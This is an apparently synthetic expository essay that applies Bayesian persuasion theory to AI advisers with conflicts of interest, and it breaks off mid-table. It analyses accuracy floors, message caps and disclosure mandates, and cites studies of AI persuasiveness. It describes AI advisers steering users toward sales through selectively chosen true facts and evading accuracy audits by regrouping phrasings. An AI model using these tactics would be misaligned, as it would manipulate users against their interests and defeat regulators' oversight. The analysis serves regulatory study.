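# Rules that limit how AI advisers can shape information, and which of them protect users

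## How an adviser can steer a decision without lying

People choosing an insurance policy, a medicine or a laptop often rely on an adviser who knows more than they do and may earn more from one choice than from another. The adviser can influence the decision while saying only true things, by selecting which facts to mention, which comparison to run and which result to put first. Economists study this as persuasion, which *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) defines as influencing behaviour by providing information, rather than by changing people's incentives or making an action easier.

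Advice of this kind increasingly comes from AI systems. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, and the companies behind them may profit from what users buy. Lawmakers and researchers have adopted or proposed several kinds of rules for advisers with conflicts of interest. These rules limit what an adviser may say, require disclosures, require the adviser to act in the client's interest, limit tailoring advice to the individual, or ban manipulation. An adviser can redesign its advice around a rule, so whether the rule protects users depends on how the adviser responds.

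### The persuasion model

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the standard model for this question. In it, a sender chooses what information to give a receiver, who then makes a decision. With an AI adviser, the sender is the system together with the company that trains and instructs it. The receiver cares about some fact that she does not know, such as whether a product would suit her. Her prior is the probability she assigns to that fact before the advice, and her posterior is the probability she assigns to it after hearing a message.

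A signal scheme is the sender's policy for which message to send in which circumstances, and it may involve chance. Formally, for each possible state of the world ω it fixes the probability π(s | ω) of sending message s. A receiver who knows the scheme and starts from the prior μ₀ revises her belief by Bayes's rule:

μ(ω | s) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′)

The sum runs over all possible states. In words, the posterior is the fraction of all s-messages that go out when ω is true.

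The sender first chooses a scheme, and the receiver sees which one. Chance then determines the fact, the sender sends a message according to the scheme, and the receiver updates her beliefs and takes the action they imply is best for her. Economists use the term "commitment" for the sender's ability to fix its scheme in advance so that the receiver can rely on it. A sender with commitment cannot quietly send the favourable message more often than it said it would.

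If a receiver reasons this way, her possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her prior. If a product suits 30% of users, no adviser can leave all of them believing that the chance is 50%, and a belief that goes up in some cases has to come down in others. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, since some signal scheme can produce any spread of posteriors with the right average. The sender can then choose the spread that leads to the actions it prefers. This leaves it plenty of room to steer decisions, because a user buys only if her belief is above some threshold. Pushing a doubtful user over the threshold wins a sale, while pushing another doubtful user further down loses no sale, since that user was not going to buy anyway.

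### The product example

Suppose a product suits 30% of users. A user gains 1 from a suitable purchase, loses 1 from an unsuitable one and gets 0 by not buying. The adviser knows whom the product suits and wants every user to buy. A user buys if, after hearing the advice, she thinks the probability that the product suits her is at least one half. At exactly one half she is indifferent, and by convention she follows the advice. The probabilities match Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, in which a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and the judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30%.

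Without advice, buying is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to the average user, so nobody buys. With full information, only the 30% whom the product suits buy it, and the average gain across all users is 0.3.

The adviser can do better for itself by recommending the product to everyone it suits and to a fraction x of those it does not. A recommendation then goes to a share 0.3 + 0.7x of users and is right with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x). Users follow it as long as that probability is at least one half, so x can be as high as 3/7. Out of 100 users, the adviser then recommends the product to the 30 it suits and to 30 of the 70 it does not, and all 60 buy. The other 40 correctly learn that the product does not suit them. The posteriors average to the prior, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

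| Advice | Suited buyers per 100 users | Unsuited buyers per 100 users | Share who buy | Average user's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Full information | 30 | 0 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Adviser's best scheme | 30 | 30 | 60% | 0 |

No scheme can sell to more than 60% of users. Every buyer must hold a posterior of at least one half, so if more than 60% bought, the average posterior across all users would exceed the prior of 0.3, which it must equal. By the same reasoning, in any decision of this kind the adviser can sell to at most twice the share of users whom the product suits, or to everyone once that share reaches one half.

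The adviser can do all this without making a false statement. It could run a compatibility check that passes every suitable product and three in seven unsuitable ones, then report each result faithfully. It steers the decision by choosing that check. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is in the same position. The law requires him to report the full outcome of his investigation, but he decides which tests to order and which witnesses to call. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

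The users in the example also understand what the adviser is doing, yet its advice is still worth nothing to them on average. Those who hear "buy" are exactly indifferent between buying and not buying, because the adviser would lose sales if it made the recommendation any more reliable.

### When a rule binds

Sales figures alone are not enough to judge whether a rule has helped users. Suppose a rule cuts the share of users who buy a product from 60% to 30%. If the product suits all 30 buyers in every 100 users, the average gain is 0.3, the most that good advice could achieve. If it suits only 15 of the 30, the average gain is still zero. The average gain is not enough on its own either, because it is zero both when nobody buys and when 30 users in 100 gain and 30 others lose the same amount. Judging a rule therefore requires both the share of users who buy and the average user's gain.

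A rule is binding if it changes the outcome even after the sender chooses its best response to the rule. In the product example, the unregulated outcome is 60% and zero, so a rule is binding if either number changes when the sender uses the permitted signal scheme that sells the most.

A ban on false statements does not bind the adviser, because the adviser's best scheme contains none. Nor does a requirement to recommend the product to everyone it suits, because the scheme already does that. A ban on all advice does bind, cutting purchases from 60% to zero, but the average user's gain stays at zero. A rule must bind to protect users, but it protects them on average only if it raises their average gain above zero. The highest average gain any rule can achieve is 0.3.

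### What a rule can restrict

The most direct rules limit the adviser's messages. They can forbid some signaling schemes, require the adviser to state certain facts about the options, or ban certain ways of presenting them. *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi, 2021) lists law and professional integrity among the sources of such limits. The obvious example is a minimum accuracy for recommendations.

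A rule can also change what the receiver knows about the sender: that it is an AI, what its operator has instructed it to achieve, or who pays it and for what. The model gives some reason to doubt that this protects users. Its receiver already knows that the adviser wants every sale and exactly how it chooses its recommendations, yet still buys 60% of the time. Disclosing a motive can help only users who had not already assumed it, or who had too favorable a view of how the adviser chooses its recommendations.

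Duties of loyalty, best-interest standards and bans on commissions target the adviser's aims. If the adviser were rewarded for the user's gain and not for the sale, its best strategy would be to give full information. Then 30% of users would buy, the average gain would be 0.3, and nobody would need to police the adviser's wording. However, outsiders can read an adviser's messages much more easily than its aims.

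The remaining factor is what the adviser knows about the user. The product example assumes that every user has the same prior and the same stakes. Real users differ in both, and an adviser that can tell them apart may use a different scheme for each. Limits on personalization are meant to prevent this.

### How well an AI adviser fits the model

Commitment is the assumption that most needs defending. Kamenica's example is a school that grades many students. The model still holds if the school knows every student's ability before it chooses a grading policy, provided that the policy is public knowledge. An AI adviser resembles the school in scale. One system with one set of instructions answers millions of users, so the rate at which it recommends a product to people the product doesn't suit is fairly stable, as it never was for a single salesperson. But users rarely see the instructions or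 the training that make up the policy, and each sees only their own conversations. For this reason, *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) rejects the commitment model for language models altogether. It argues that the adviser speaks after seeing the facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders have verified.

How much the adviser loses without commitment depends on what users can check. If users can't verify what it says, an adviser that wants every sale will send everyone whichever message sells best, so the message carries no information and nobody buys. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that such a sender can regain credibility by degrading the information that serves it, but this doesn't work when the user's only choice is whether to buy one product. If the adviser instead shows provable evidence,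 which it can withhold but not forge, it can recover the full 60%. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) proves this for senders with aims of this kind who can always run at least one test.

Their construction can be applied to the product example. Suppose the adviser privately runs two independent tests, each of which a suitable product always passes and an unsuitable one passes about 24% of the time, and shows the user one pass if there is one. An unsuitable product produces at least one pass in about 43% of cases, which is the 3/7 of the original scheme. A user who takes the pass at face value puts the chance that the product is suitable at 64%, while one who allows for the hidden test puts it at 50% and still buys. An AI adviser that reads hundreds of reviews before quoting one has the same kind of opportunity.

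*Credible Persuasion* (2022) covers an intermediate case, in which receivers observe the overall mix of messages but not the policy behind it. The sender can therefore cheat only in ways that leave the mix unchanged. An adviser that earns the same from every sale gains nothing by changing which 60% of users hear a recommendation, so its best scheme remains credible. If unsuitable products carried a higher margin, the adviser would have an incentive to change who hears the recommendation, which would give users a reason to ignore it.

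Even where commitment is doubtful, the 60% figure is useful because Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more. It is therefore the most the adviser can sell to users who reason correctly. The advice also can't leave those users worse off on average, since they could always ignore it. Users who misread signals have no such guarantee. For instance, *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models framing as something that can shift a user's prior belief.

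### How capable current AI advisers are

A capable adviser must be able to change people's views and choices in conversation and to work out the most profitable advice that a rule still allows. A clumsy adviser may never find that advice, so a rule that does not really constrain advisers can look effective for a while.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current measurement of AI persuasion. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. The AI systems moved ratings 8.2 points more than ordinary crowd workers did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite competitive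 debaters. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something neutral, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

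The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching fell to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion well (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims did (0.75). Because the limit changed speed, length and content together, the result cannot prove that the number of claims alone caused the advantage. Still, an adviser that can make 37 claims has much more room to choose what the user hears than one that can make 12.

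Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The receiver in the model gives a claim less weight to allow for the chance that it is false or hand-picked. Participants mostly did not, which suggests that the 60% ceiling is optimistic for real users.

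When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring about political opinions but less so about purchases, which a user can complete before the conversation ends. The experiments leave a gap here because no participant stood to lose their own money on something unsuitable. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text.

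By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between language models and humans (a standardized difference of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09), though results varied widely between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ran from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The age of the models is probably only part of the reason the results differ from later ones. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single static message, which removes the AI's advantage in volume, and Hackenburg and colleagues also found parity once they had slowed the AI down.

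Training helps an adviser work out the most profitable advice. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes test environments, based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, in which one language model tries to shift another's stance on a seven-point scale. The strongest sender tested, DeepSeek-R1, moved the receiver 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 over three rounds. Cheng and You then trained a small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the receiver moved toward the position it was arguing for. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and it also improved against receivers it had not trained with. The receivers were language models, so these results are only weak evidence of how people would respond. Still, a company that trained its adviser by rewarding completed sales would be doing much the same thing, without writing an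 instruction to steer anyone.

Current models not trained for strategic vagueness are surprisingly bad at it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models a number between 0 and 1 to report, and a payoff for getting the receiver to guess somewhat too high. In theory, a strategic sender should name only a broad range. The models mostly stated the true number plus the amount by which they wanted the receiver to overshoot, so a receiver who knew that amount could subtract it to recover the true number. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the researchers told them how many ranges the strategic solution has, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the models without reasoning training never exceeded 0.5%. An auditor who tested one of these reasoning models under neutral instructions would find it frank,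 but would learn little about how it behaves once its operator adds the hint.

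## Limits on which signals may be sent

A regulator can require an adviser's messages to meet a minimum level of reliability on average or individually. An adviser that only has to meet the average can offset bad recommendations with good ones, so the two rules can have very different effects even when the minimum is the same.

### Average and per-message constraints

Babichenko and colleagues express both approaches as limits on the beliefs that messages produce. Let P(s) be the share of users who receive message s, and μₛ the posterior it gives them. Choose any continuous function f that assigns a number to each posterior, such as the chance that a user who acts on that belief makes a mistake. An average constraint with limit L then requires

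Σ P(s) f(μₛ) ≤ L

where the sum runs over all messages. A per-message constraint requires

f(μₛ) ≤ L for every message s that the adviser ever sends.

One example is a platform that gives advertisers information about the person who is about to see an ad. If f measures how much a message reveals about that person, a per-message constraint rules out very revealing messages even when they are rare. An average constraint allows them as long as most messages reveal little, so it protects groups better than individuals.

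A scheme that meets a per-message constraint also meets the average constraint with the same f and L. The reverse is not true, and some average constraints have no effect. If a product suits 30% of users, their confidence that it suits them must average 30%, so a rule capping average confidence at 40% permits every scheme. Applying the same cap to each message would stop all sales, because nobody buys when less than 50% confident.

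### Accuracy floors in the product example

Suppose a rule requires the adviser to be right for at least 70% of users, where being right means telling a suited user to buy or an unsuited user not to. Out of 100 users, the adviser's best scheme correctly tells 30 to buy and 40 not to. This already meets the requirement, so the rule changes nothing. An adviser that told everyone not to buy would also be right for 70.

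An accuracy floor of 90% does constrain the adviser, which may now be wrong about only 10 users in 100. It uses all 10 errors to make sales, recommending the product to the 30 users it suits and to 10 it does not. As a result, 40% of users buy and the average gain is 0.2. For any floor α above 70%, the share of users who buy is 1.3 − α and the average gain is α − 0.7.

The effect of an accuracy floor depends heavily on how many users the product suits. Without a rule, the adviser sells to one unsuited user for every suited one, so its error rate equals the share of users whom the product suits. If a product suits only 8% of users, the adviser's best scheme is right 92% of the time, so a 90% floor does not constrain it, even though users' average gain is zero. The floor is also weaker if the regulator counts answers in which the adviser has no stake. If 100 such answers, all correct, are added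 to 100 about the product, a 90% floor allows 20 errors in total. The adviser can make all 20 in its answers about the product, which raises sales from 40% to 50% and halves users' average gain to 0.1.

A per-message floor avoids both problems. Suppose each recommendation to buy must be right with probability at least c, where c is one half or more. Only 30 users in 100 are suited, and they must make up at least a share c of the buyers, so at most a share 0.3/c of all users can buy. The adviser reaches that limit by recommending the product to every suited user and to unsuited ones until only a share c of its recommendations are right. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) describes such a limit as a probability budget, because every persuasive message uses up some of a fixed supply of favourable cases. At the limit, a share c of the buyers gain 1 and the rest lose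 1, so the average gain across all users is (2c − 1) × 0.3/c, or 0.6 − 0.3/c.

| Rule | Share who buy | Average user's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60% | 0 |
| Right about 70% of users overall | 60% | 0 |
| Right about 90% of users overall | 40% | 0.2 |
| Each recommendation right with probability 0.5 | 60% | 0 |
| Each recommendation right with probability 0.75 | 40% | 0.2 |
| Each recommendation right with probability 0.9 | 33% | 0.27 |
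| Each recommendation right with probability 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Only "buy" or "don't buy" allowed | 60% | 0 |

A 75% floor on each recommendation has the same effect as a 90% floor on all advice. The 90% figure is higher because it also counts 60 correct "don't buy" messages, which lose the adviser no sales it could have kept. A floor of c on each recommendation also guarantees buyers an average gain of at least 2c − 1, whatever share of users the product suits. Any such floor above one half constrains the adviser and leaves users better off on average. The adviser makes its recommendations exactly as accurate as the rule requires, so the regulator in effect chooses the quality of the advice.

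### How much the adviser keeps under each kind of constraint

If the average and per-message constraints require the same minimum accuracy, the adviser sells more under the average constraint. In the product example, the difference is largest when the required accuracy is 70%, where sales are 60% under the average constraint and 43% under the per-message constraint, a ratio of 1.4.

In general, the ratio of the sender's payoff under an average constraint to its payoff under a per-message constraint has no upper limit. Babichenko and colleagues show this with two equally likely states and a sender whose payoff is zero until the receiver's belief in one of the states passes 50%, then rises in a straight line to 1 at certainty. Suppose a rule limits that belief to 51%. If the rule applies only to the average, it has no effect, because the belief must average 50% anyway, so the sender reveals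 everything and earns 0.5. The sender can earn only about 0.02 if the rule applies to every message. The ratio grows without bound as the limit approaches 50%.

They also give conditions under which the gap stays small. Suppose the functions f are convex, and merging two messages never divides the sender's payoff by more than M. With m constraints, the sender then earns at most M^m times as much under the average version as under the per-message version. In the online ad auctions they study, M is 2. An adviser that earns money only from sales does not meet this condition, because merging a message that sells with one that does not can lose the entire sale. So for such an adviser, an average rule is not guaranteed to come close to the per-message rule.

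The best scheme under average constraints can also require more messages. With k possible states, an adviser facing per-message constraints never needs more than k different messages, however many constraints there are. With m average constraints, it may need up to k + m. A per-message constraint only narrows the set of beliefs the adviser can choose from, but each average constraint adds a condition that the whole mix of messages must satisfy, and meeting it exactly may take one more message.

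This extra complexity offers little protection against a capable adviser. For a fixed number of states, Babichenko and colleagues give a fast algorithm that comes as close to the best scheme as desired while breaking each average constraint by at most a small chosen amount. If some scheme satisfies all the constraints with room to spare, the algorithm doesn't need to break any. The problem becomes hard only when many facts matter to the decision.

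### Limits on the number and precision of messages

Some rules restrict the form of the advice but not its accuracy. The simplest would let the adviser say only "buy" or "don't buy". This has no effect in the product example, since the adviser's best scheme uses just those two messages. More generally, an adviser can merge all the messages that lead to the same action. If each of them made buying the best choice, the merged message does too, because the belief it produces is an average of the beliefs they produced. Aybas and Turkel note that a cap on the number of messages has no effect once it reaches the number of states or the number of actions, whichever is smaller.

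Tighter caps on the number of messages can reduce the sender's payoff, but by less as the number of messages grows. Aybas and Turkel prove that adding one message to k existing ones raises the sender's payoff, measured from the sender's worst outcome, by at most 2/(k − 1) of its current value. A third message can therefore at most triple the payoff, and an eleventh can raise it by at most 22%.

A cap on how many different messages an adviser can send can hurt users as well as the adviser. In Aybas and Turkel's model, suppose there are five laptops, each of which suits a different 20% of users. A user gains 1 from the right laptop and loses 1 from a wrong one, and the adviser earns the same from any sale. With five messages, the adviser can match every user to the right laptop, so everyone buys and the average gain is 1. With only two, its best scheme is to recommend one laptop to the 20%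 it suits and another 20% it doesn't, and to tell everyone else to buy nothing. Sales fall to 40% and the average gain falls to zero, because the adviser can no longer match every user to the right laptop but still earns money from selling the wrong one.

Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2018), in *Persuasion with Limited Communication*, find that a cap on the number of messages can do great harm even when the sender and receiver want the same thing. In one version of their model, the sender is a mediator who knows what each buyer would pay and wants to help the receiver, a seller, earn as much as possible. The seller sets one price for each message. Suppose buyers' values are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and each doubling of the price halves the share of buyers who would pay it. Any one of these prices then earns an average of 1 per buyer, while a seller who knew every buyer's value would earn 5.5.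 With two messages she earns less than 2, because no price can earn more from part of the market than from the whole. With M messages and n possible values, the share of full-information revenue she keeps can shrink in proportion to M/n. The combined gain of buyers and seller falls much less, since it can get close to its maximum with a number of messages that grows only with the logarithm of n.

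Regulators can also limit precision, by adding noise or by restricting what the adviser may find out. In *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, Ichihashi (2019) studies a regulator who caps how informative the sender's most informative signal can be when the receiver has two possible actions. He proves that if the sender wants the same action in every state, such a cap never changes the receiver's payoff, and it can lower the sender's but never raise it.

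The product example shows why. Suppose the adviser may use only a test that gives the right answer for 80% of suited users and 80% of unsuited ones. A pass raises the probability that the product suits the user to 63%. The adviser recommends the product to everyone who passes, then to some who failed, until it suits only half of the people who get the recommendation. Sales fall from 60% to about 50%, and the average gain is still zero. Whenever a noisier test leaves buyers with some benefit, the adviser can eliminate that benefit by making more sales.

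Combining a cap on precision with an accuracy floor can do harm. When the adviser has full knowledge and each recommendation must be right at least 75% of the time, the average gain is 0.2. If the adviser is limited to the 80% test, no recommendation can be right more than 63% of the time, so the floor bars it from recommending the product and the gain drops to zero.

Caps on precision can help users when their interests partly align with the adviser's. In one of Ichihashi's examples, three cases are equally likely: a purchase benefits both sides, benefits only the adviser, or harms both, as it might if the user returned the product and complained. An unrestricted adviser recommends buying in the first two cases, which leaves the user with an average gain of zero. If the regulator lets the adviser learn only whether the first case holds, the adviser can't tell the other two apart. It has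 no reason to recommend buying in them, because it would lose from a sale as often as it gained. The user's average gain rises to 1/3. But the regulator has to choose the cap carefully, because the gain would fall back to zero if the adviser could learn nothing.

A limit on each message may also have no effect over a whole conversation. Suppose no message may change a user's probability by more than 10 percentage points. A single message then can't raise a prior of 30% to the 50% needed for a sale. But the adviser could send a series of messages, each equally likely to raise or lower the user's belief by 10 points, and stop when the belief reaches 0 or 50%. The belief reaches 50% for 60% of users, after an average of six messages per conversation, so the adviser sells as much as it would without the rule. *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (Ni, Shen and Tang, 2023) analyses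 such sequences in general. Some restrictions reduce what the adviser can achieve however many messages it sends, while others let it recover its full unrestricted payoff. Rules for chatbots therefore need to limit the belief a user holds when she decides.

### Standards set by the receiver

Users can set limits themselves by committing in advance to how they will respond. If they would buy only on recommendations that were at least 75% reliable, the adviser would have to meet that standard, and the outcome would be the same as under a 75% floor. But the commitment is hard to keep, because a user who hears a 60% reliable recommendation does better by buying, and an adviser that expects her to give in has no reason to make its recommendations more reliable. A company with fixed purchasing rules can keep such a commitment more easily than someone shopping alone.

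Another approach is to limit how often the receiver can accept. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) gives the example of a professor who praises two students equally because he wants both to get interviews. When the hiring committee says that it can interview only one, he admits that one is a bit stronger, because he would rather see the stronger student succeed.

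They prove that with two states and two actions, a tighter limit leaves the receiver at least as well off if two conditions hold. The limit must leave room to accept every good case, and whichever action the receiver takes, the sender must do at least as well when that action is right for the receiver as when it is wrong. In the product example, suppose at most 40% of users can buy, and unsuited buyers cost the adviser a little in returns. Out of every 100 users, the adviser then sells to the 30 who are suited and 10 who are not, so users gain 0.2 on average. With a limit of 30%, they would get the full gain of 0.3.

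The condition on the sender's preferences is essential. If unsuited buyers were slightly more profitable, the adviser would fill the 40 places with 20 suited and 20 unsuited users, the worst mix that users would still accept. The average gain would stay at zero, and 10 suited users would miss out. An adviser that earned the same from everyone would have no reason to prefer one mix over another.

With more than two states, a limit can leave users worse off on average even when the sender's preferences meet the condition. Su and colleagues give an example that could describe premium, mid-range and basic products, each the best match for a third of users. The adviser earns 10 by selling the premium product to premium or mid-range users, 2 by selling the mid-range product to mid-range or basic users, and 1 by selling the basic product to basic users. Without a limit, it sells the premium product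 to premium and mid-range users and the basic product to basic users, and the average user's payoff is 3. If at most half of users can buy the premium product, some mid-range users get the mid-range product, which is better for them. But the adviser can then mix basic users in with them and sell both groups the mid-range product. The basic users lose more than the mid-range users gain, so the average payoff falls to 17/6, or about 2.83.

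The argument for fixing the share of acceptances in advance is stronger when the receiver knows little about the sender. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, consider a receiver who knows neither the sender's bias nor what information it could provide. She knows only that the sender partly shares her interests and may also favour some actions for their own sake. Their example is a chief executive who asks managers to evaluate staff before layoffs and tells each division to cut 10%, whatever the results. A manager who wants a larger team cannot get one by designing a lenient evaluation, so the manager's only remaining aim is the one the chief executive shares, to identify the right people to dismiss.

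Bergemann and colleagues measure the receiver's worst-case loss compared with what she could have achieved if she had known the sender's preferences and options. A fixed quota minimises that loss. If she instead makes the best choice after each message, the loss can be as large as the entire value of full information, as it is for users in the product example. The quota still sometimes forces her to accept too many cases or too few. With two actions, the best quota balances the worst-case losses from these two errors.

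*Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) combines a quota with a minimum standard. The sender wants approval and privately knows how accurate a test it can run. When a product suits 30% of users, a test that is right 70% of the time passes 42% of them, while a perfect test passes only 30%. A receiver who approved every sufficiently convincing result would therefore give a sender with a perfect test a reason to hide its accuracy. Instead, the receiver commits to a quota, which fixes the overall rate of approval. She starts with the most convincing results and works down until she reaches the quota, but never approves a case that is more likely to be bad than good. Once the sender can fill the quota, it gains nothing by making its evidence vaguer.

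With a quota of 30%, a sender with a perfect test can reveal everything and give users the full gain of 0.3. With the 80% test, users buy on 30 of the 38 passes and gain 0.08 on average, slightly less than the 0.10 they would get by buying on every pass. The quota causes this small loss, but it also removes the sender's reason to hide a better test. The minimum standard stays at one half so that imperfect tests can still help. A standard of 75% would exclude the 80% test. Gan and Li assume that a sender indifferent between tests chooses the one that is best for the receiver. But an adviser that cares only about sales would profit just as much from filling the 30 places with 15 suited and 15 unsuited users.

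### Enforcing an accuracy floor on free-form text

A per-message floor requires that, among all users who receive a given message, at least a share c are suited to the product. If the adviser could send only two fixed messages, a regulator could count the users who received each. But a chatbot rarely writes the same text twice, so the regulator has to decide which texts count as the same message.

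Grouping messages too broadly turns an accuracy requirement for each message into a requirement for their average. Suppose an adviser calls the product "an excellent match" for 20 users and is always right, then calls it "well worth considering" for another 20 and is right half the time. If a regulator counts both phrases as recommendations, 30 out of 40 are right, which satisfies a 75% floor. Yet the users who heard the second phrase gained nothing on average. The adviser can exploit this further if the group covers several products. If it also makes 60 recommendations of another product that are always right, it can return to its unrestricted scheme for the first product, where 30 out of 60 recommendations are right, and still be right in 90 cases out of 120.

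The regulator also has to decide what counts as a recommendation. An adviser can persuade a user by describing three real strengths of a product without ever suggesting that she buy it. The regulator needs to know how likely the user thought the product was to suit her when she made her decision, which depends on the whole conversation and on what she believed beforehand. A record of the adviser's recommendations would not be enough. Babichenko and colleagues make the same point about average constraints in general, since two schemes can recommend the same actions equally often while producing different beliefs. The regulator would need full transcripts, including those of users who did not buy, and some way to estimate how people understood them.

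Finally, the regulator has to know whether the advice was right. A floor on overall accuracy also covers users who were told not to buy, and usually nobody finds out whether the product would have suited them. A floor on recommendations is easier to check because most of the relevant users bought the product, but the outcome may still be unknown for years. Many people with an unsuitable insurance policy never make a claim, and a reckless investment sometimes does well. Returns and complaints identify only the buyers who noticed a problem. Statistical audits can use samples, but they still need a way to determine what the right advice was. The adviser may have the best estimate of whether a product suits each user, but if the regulator relied on that estimate, the adviser could meet the floor by overstating it.

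A limit on the share of users who buy is much easier to enforce, because the regulator only needs to count sales. But the regulator still has to know roughly what share of users the product suits to set the limit. If the limit is 30% and the product suits 50%, at least 20 of every 100 users go without a product that suits them.

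## Mandatory disclosure of facts about the options

A regulator can require that users receive certain facts about their options, such as a test result, a list of side effects or the total cost of a loan, and leave the conclusion to them instead of judging the advice. Disclosures about the adviser itself, such as its commission or the fact that it is an AI, work differently. Facts about the options are directly useful to a user who receives and understands them, but the adviser still decides what else to say.

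### Why sellers might disclose without a rule

A well-known argument in economics implies that such rules are unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. If sellers can prove the quality of their products at no cost, and buyers know this, the seller with the best product will prove its quality, because buyers would otherwise assume it was average. Buyers then know that the remaining sellers have worse products, so the best of those sellers also gains by proving its quality. This continues until buyers assume that any seller who stays silent has the worst product. Economists call this process unravelling.

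If unravelling worked in the product example, the adviser would sell only to the 30% of users whom the product suits, and the average gain would be 0.3. But the adviser can avoid unravelling by running only a coarse compatibility check, because users can't treat the absence of a more exact result as bad news if no such result exists.

Unravelling also fails when proof is expensive. *When Market Unravelling Fails and Mandatory Disclosure Backfires* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2021) reviews earlier models in which only sellers above some quality level pay to disclose. Suppose quality is evenly spread from 0 to 100, buyers pay what they expect the quality to be, and proof costs 10. A seller of quality 20 earns 10 by disclosing, after paying for proof, and 10 by staying silent, because the average quality of silent sellers is 10. Sellers below 20 therefore stay silent, and forcing them to disclose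 may cost more than the information is worth.

A seller's silence is also weaker evidence of a bad product when the seller may have nothing to show. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) studies a firm whose tests can come out positive, negative or inconclusive. The firm publishes only the positive results, so buyers can't tell whether its silence means a negative result or an inconclusive one. Suppose a product suits 60 users in 100, and the adviser has conclusive evidence that it suits 18 of the 100 and doesn't suit another 12. The adviser shows the evidence to the 18 and shows nothing to the other 82. The product suits 42 of those 82, so a user who is shown nothing still puts the chance that it suits them at 51% and buys. A duty to disclose would stop the 12 users with negative evidence from buying and raise the average gain per user from 0.20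 to 0.32.

Finally, buyers have to notice when information is missing. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a product with an ingredient whose harm lies anywhere between zero and a known maximum. Some buyers know about the ingredient but not how harmful it is, while others have never heard of it. Publishing the level of harm reassures the first group but alerts some of the second. If a share ρ of buyers already know about the ingredient and publication would alert a further share Δ, a firm that sells to both groups publishes only when the harm is below a fraction ρ/(ρ + 2Δ) of the maximum. With ρ = 0.4 and Δ = 0.2, the firm stays silent whenever the harm is above half the maximum, even though disclosure is free.

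If the firm could inform the first group without alerting anyone else, Δ would be zero and the firm would always disclose. An AI adviser can nearly do this because it talks to each user separately. It can answer fully when a user asks about the ingredient, without mentioning it to anyone else. This increases disclosure, but not to the users who most need it.

### A compulsory test in the product example

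Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, represent a disclosure mandate as a floor on informativeness. Quality lies between 0 and 1, and G(s) is the probability that the quality a user expects after the advice is at most s. If the compulsory information alone would produce the distribution G_min, the adviser may use any signal scheme for which

∫₀ˣ G(s) ds ≥ ∫₀ˣ G_min(s) ds for every x between 0 and 1

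Both distributions have the same average, so the condition requires the advice to spread users' expectations at least as widely as the compulsory information would. The adviser can add information but not remove any.

Suppose the law requires a public test that is right for 80% of suited users and 80% of unsuited ones. Out of 100 users, 30 are suited to the product. A pass goes to 24 of them and to 14 of the 70 unsuited users. These 38 users put the chance that the product suits them at 24/38, or 63%, and buy, so the adviser has no reason to tell them anything more. The other 62 see a fail, and only 6 of them are suited. The adviser recommends the product to those 6 and to 6 unsuited users. Each of these 12 then sees a 50% chance that the product suits them, which is just enough for them to buy.

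Sales therefore fall from 60% to 50%, and the average gain rises from 0 to 0.10. With the test but no adviser, 38% of users would buy and the average gain would also be 0.10, so the entire gain comes from the test. The adviser adds 12 sales per 100 users, but those extra buyers break even on average.

| Compulsory public test | Suited buyers per 100 users | Unsuited buyers per 100 users | Share who buy | Average user's gain |
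|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 60% | 0 |
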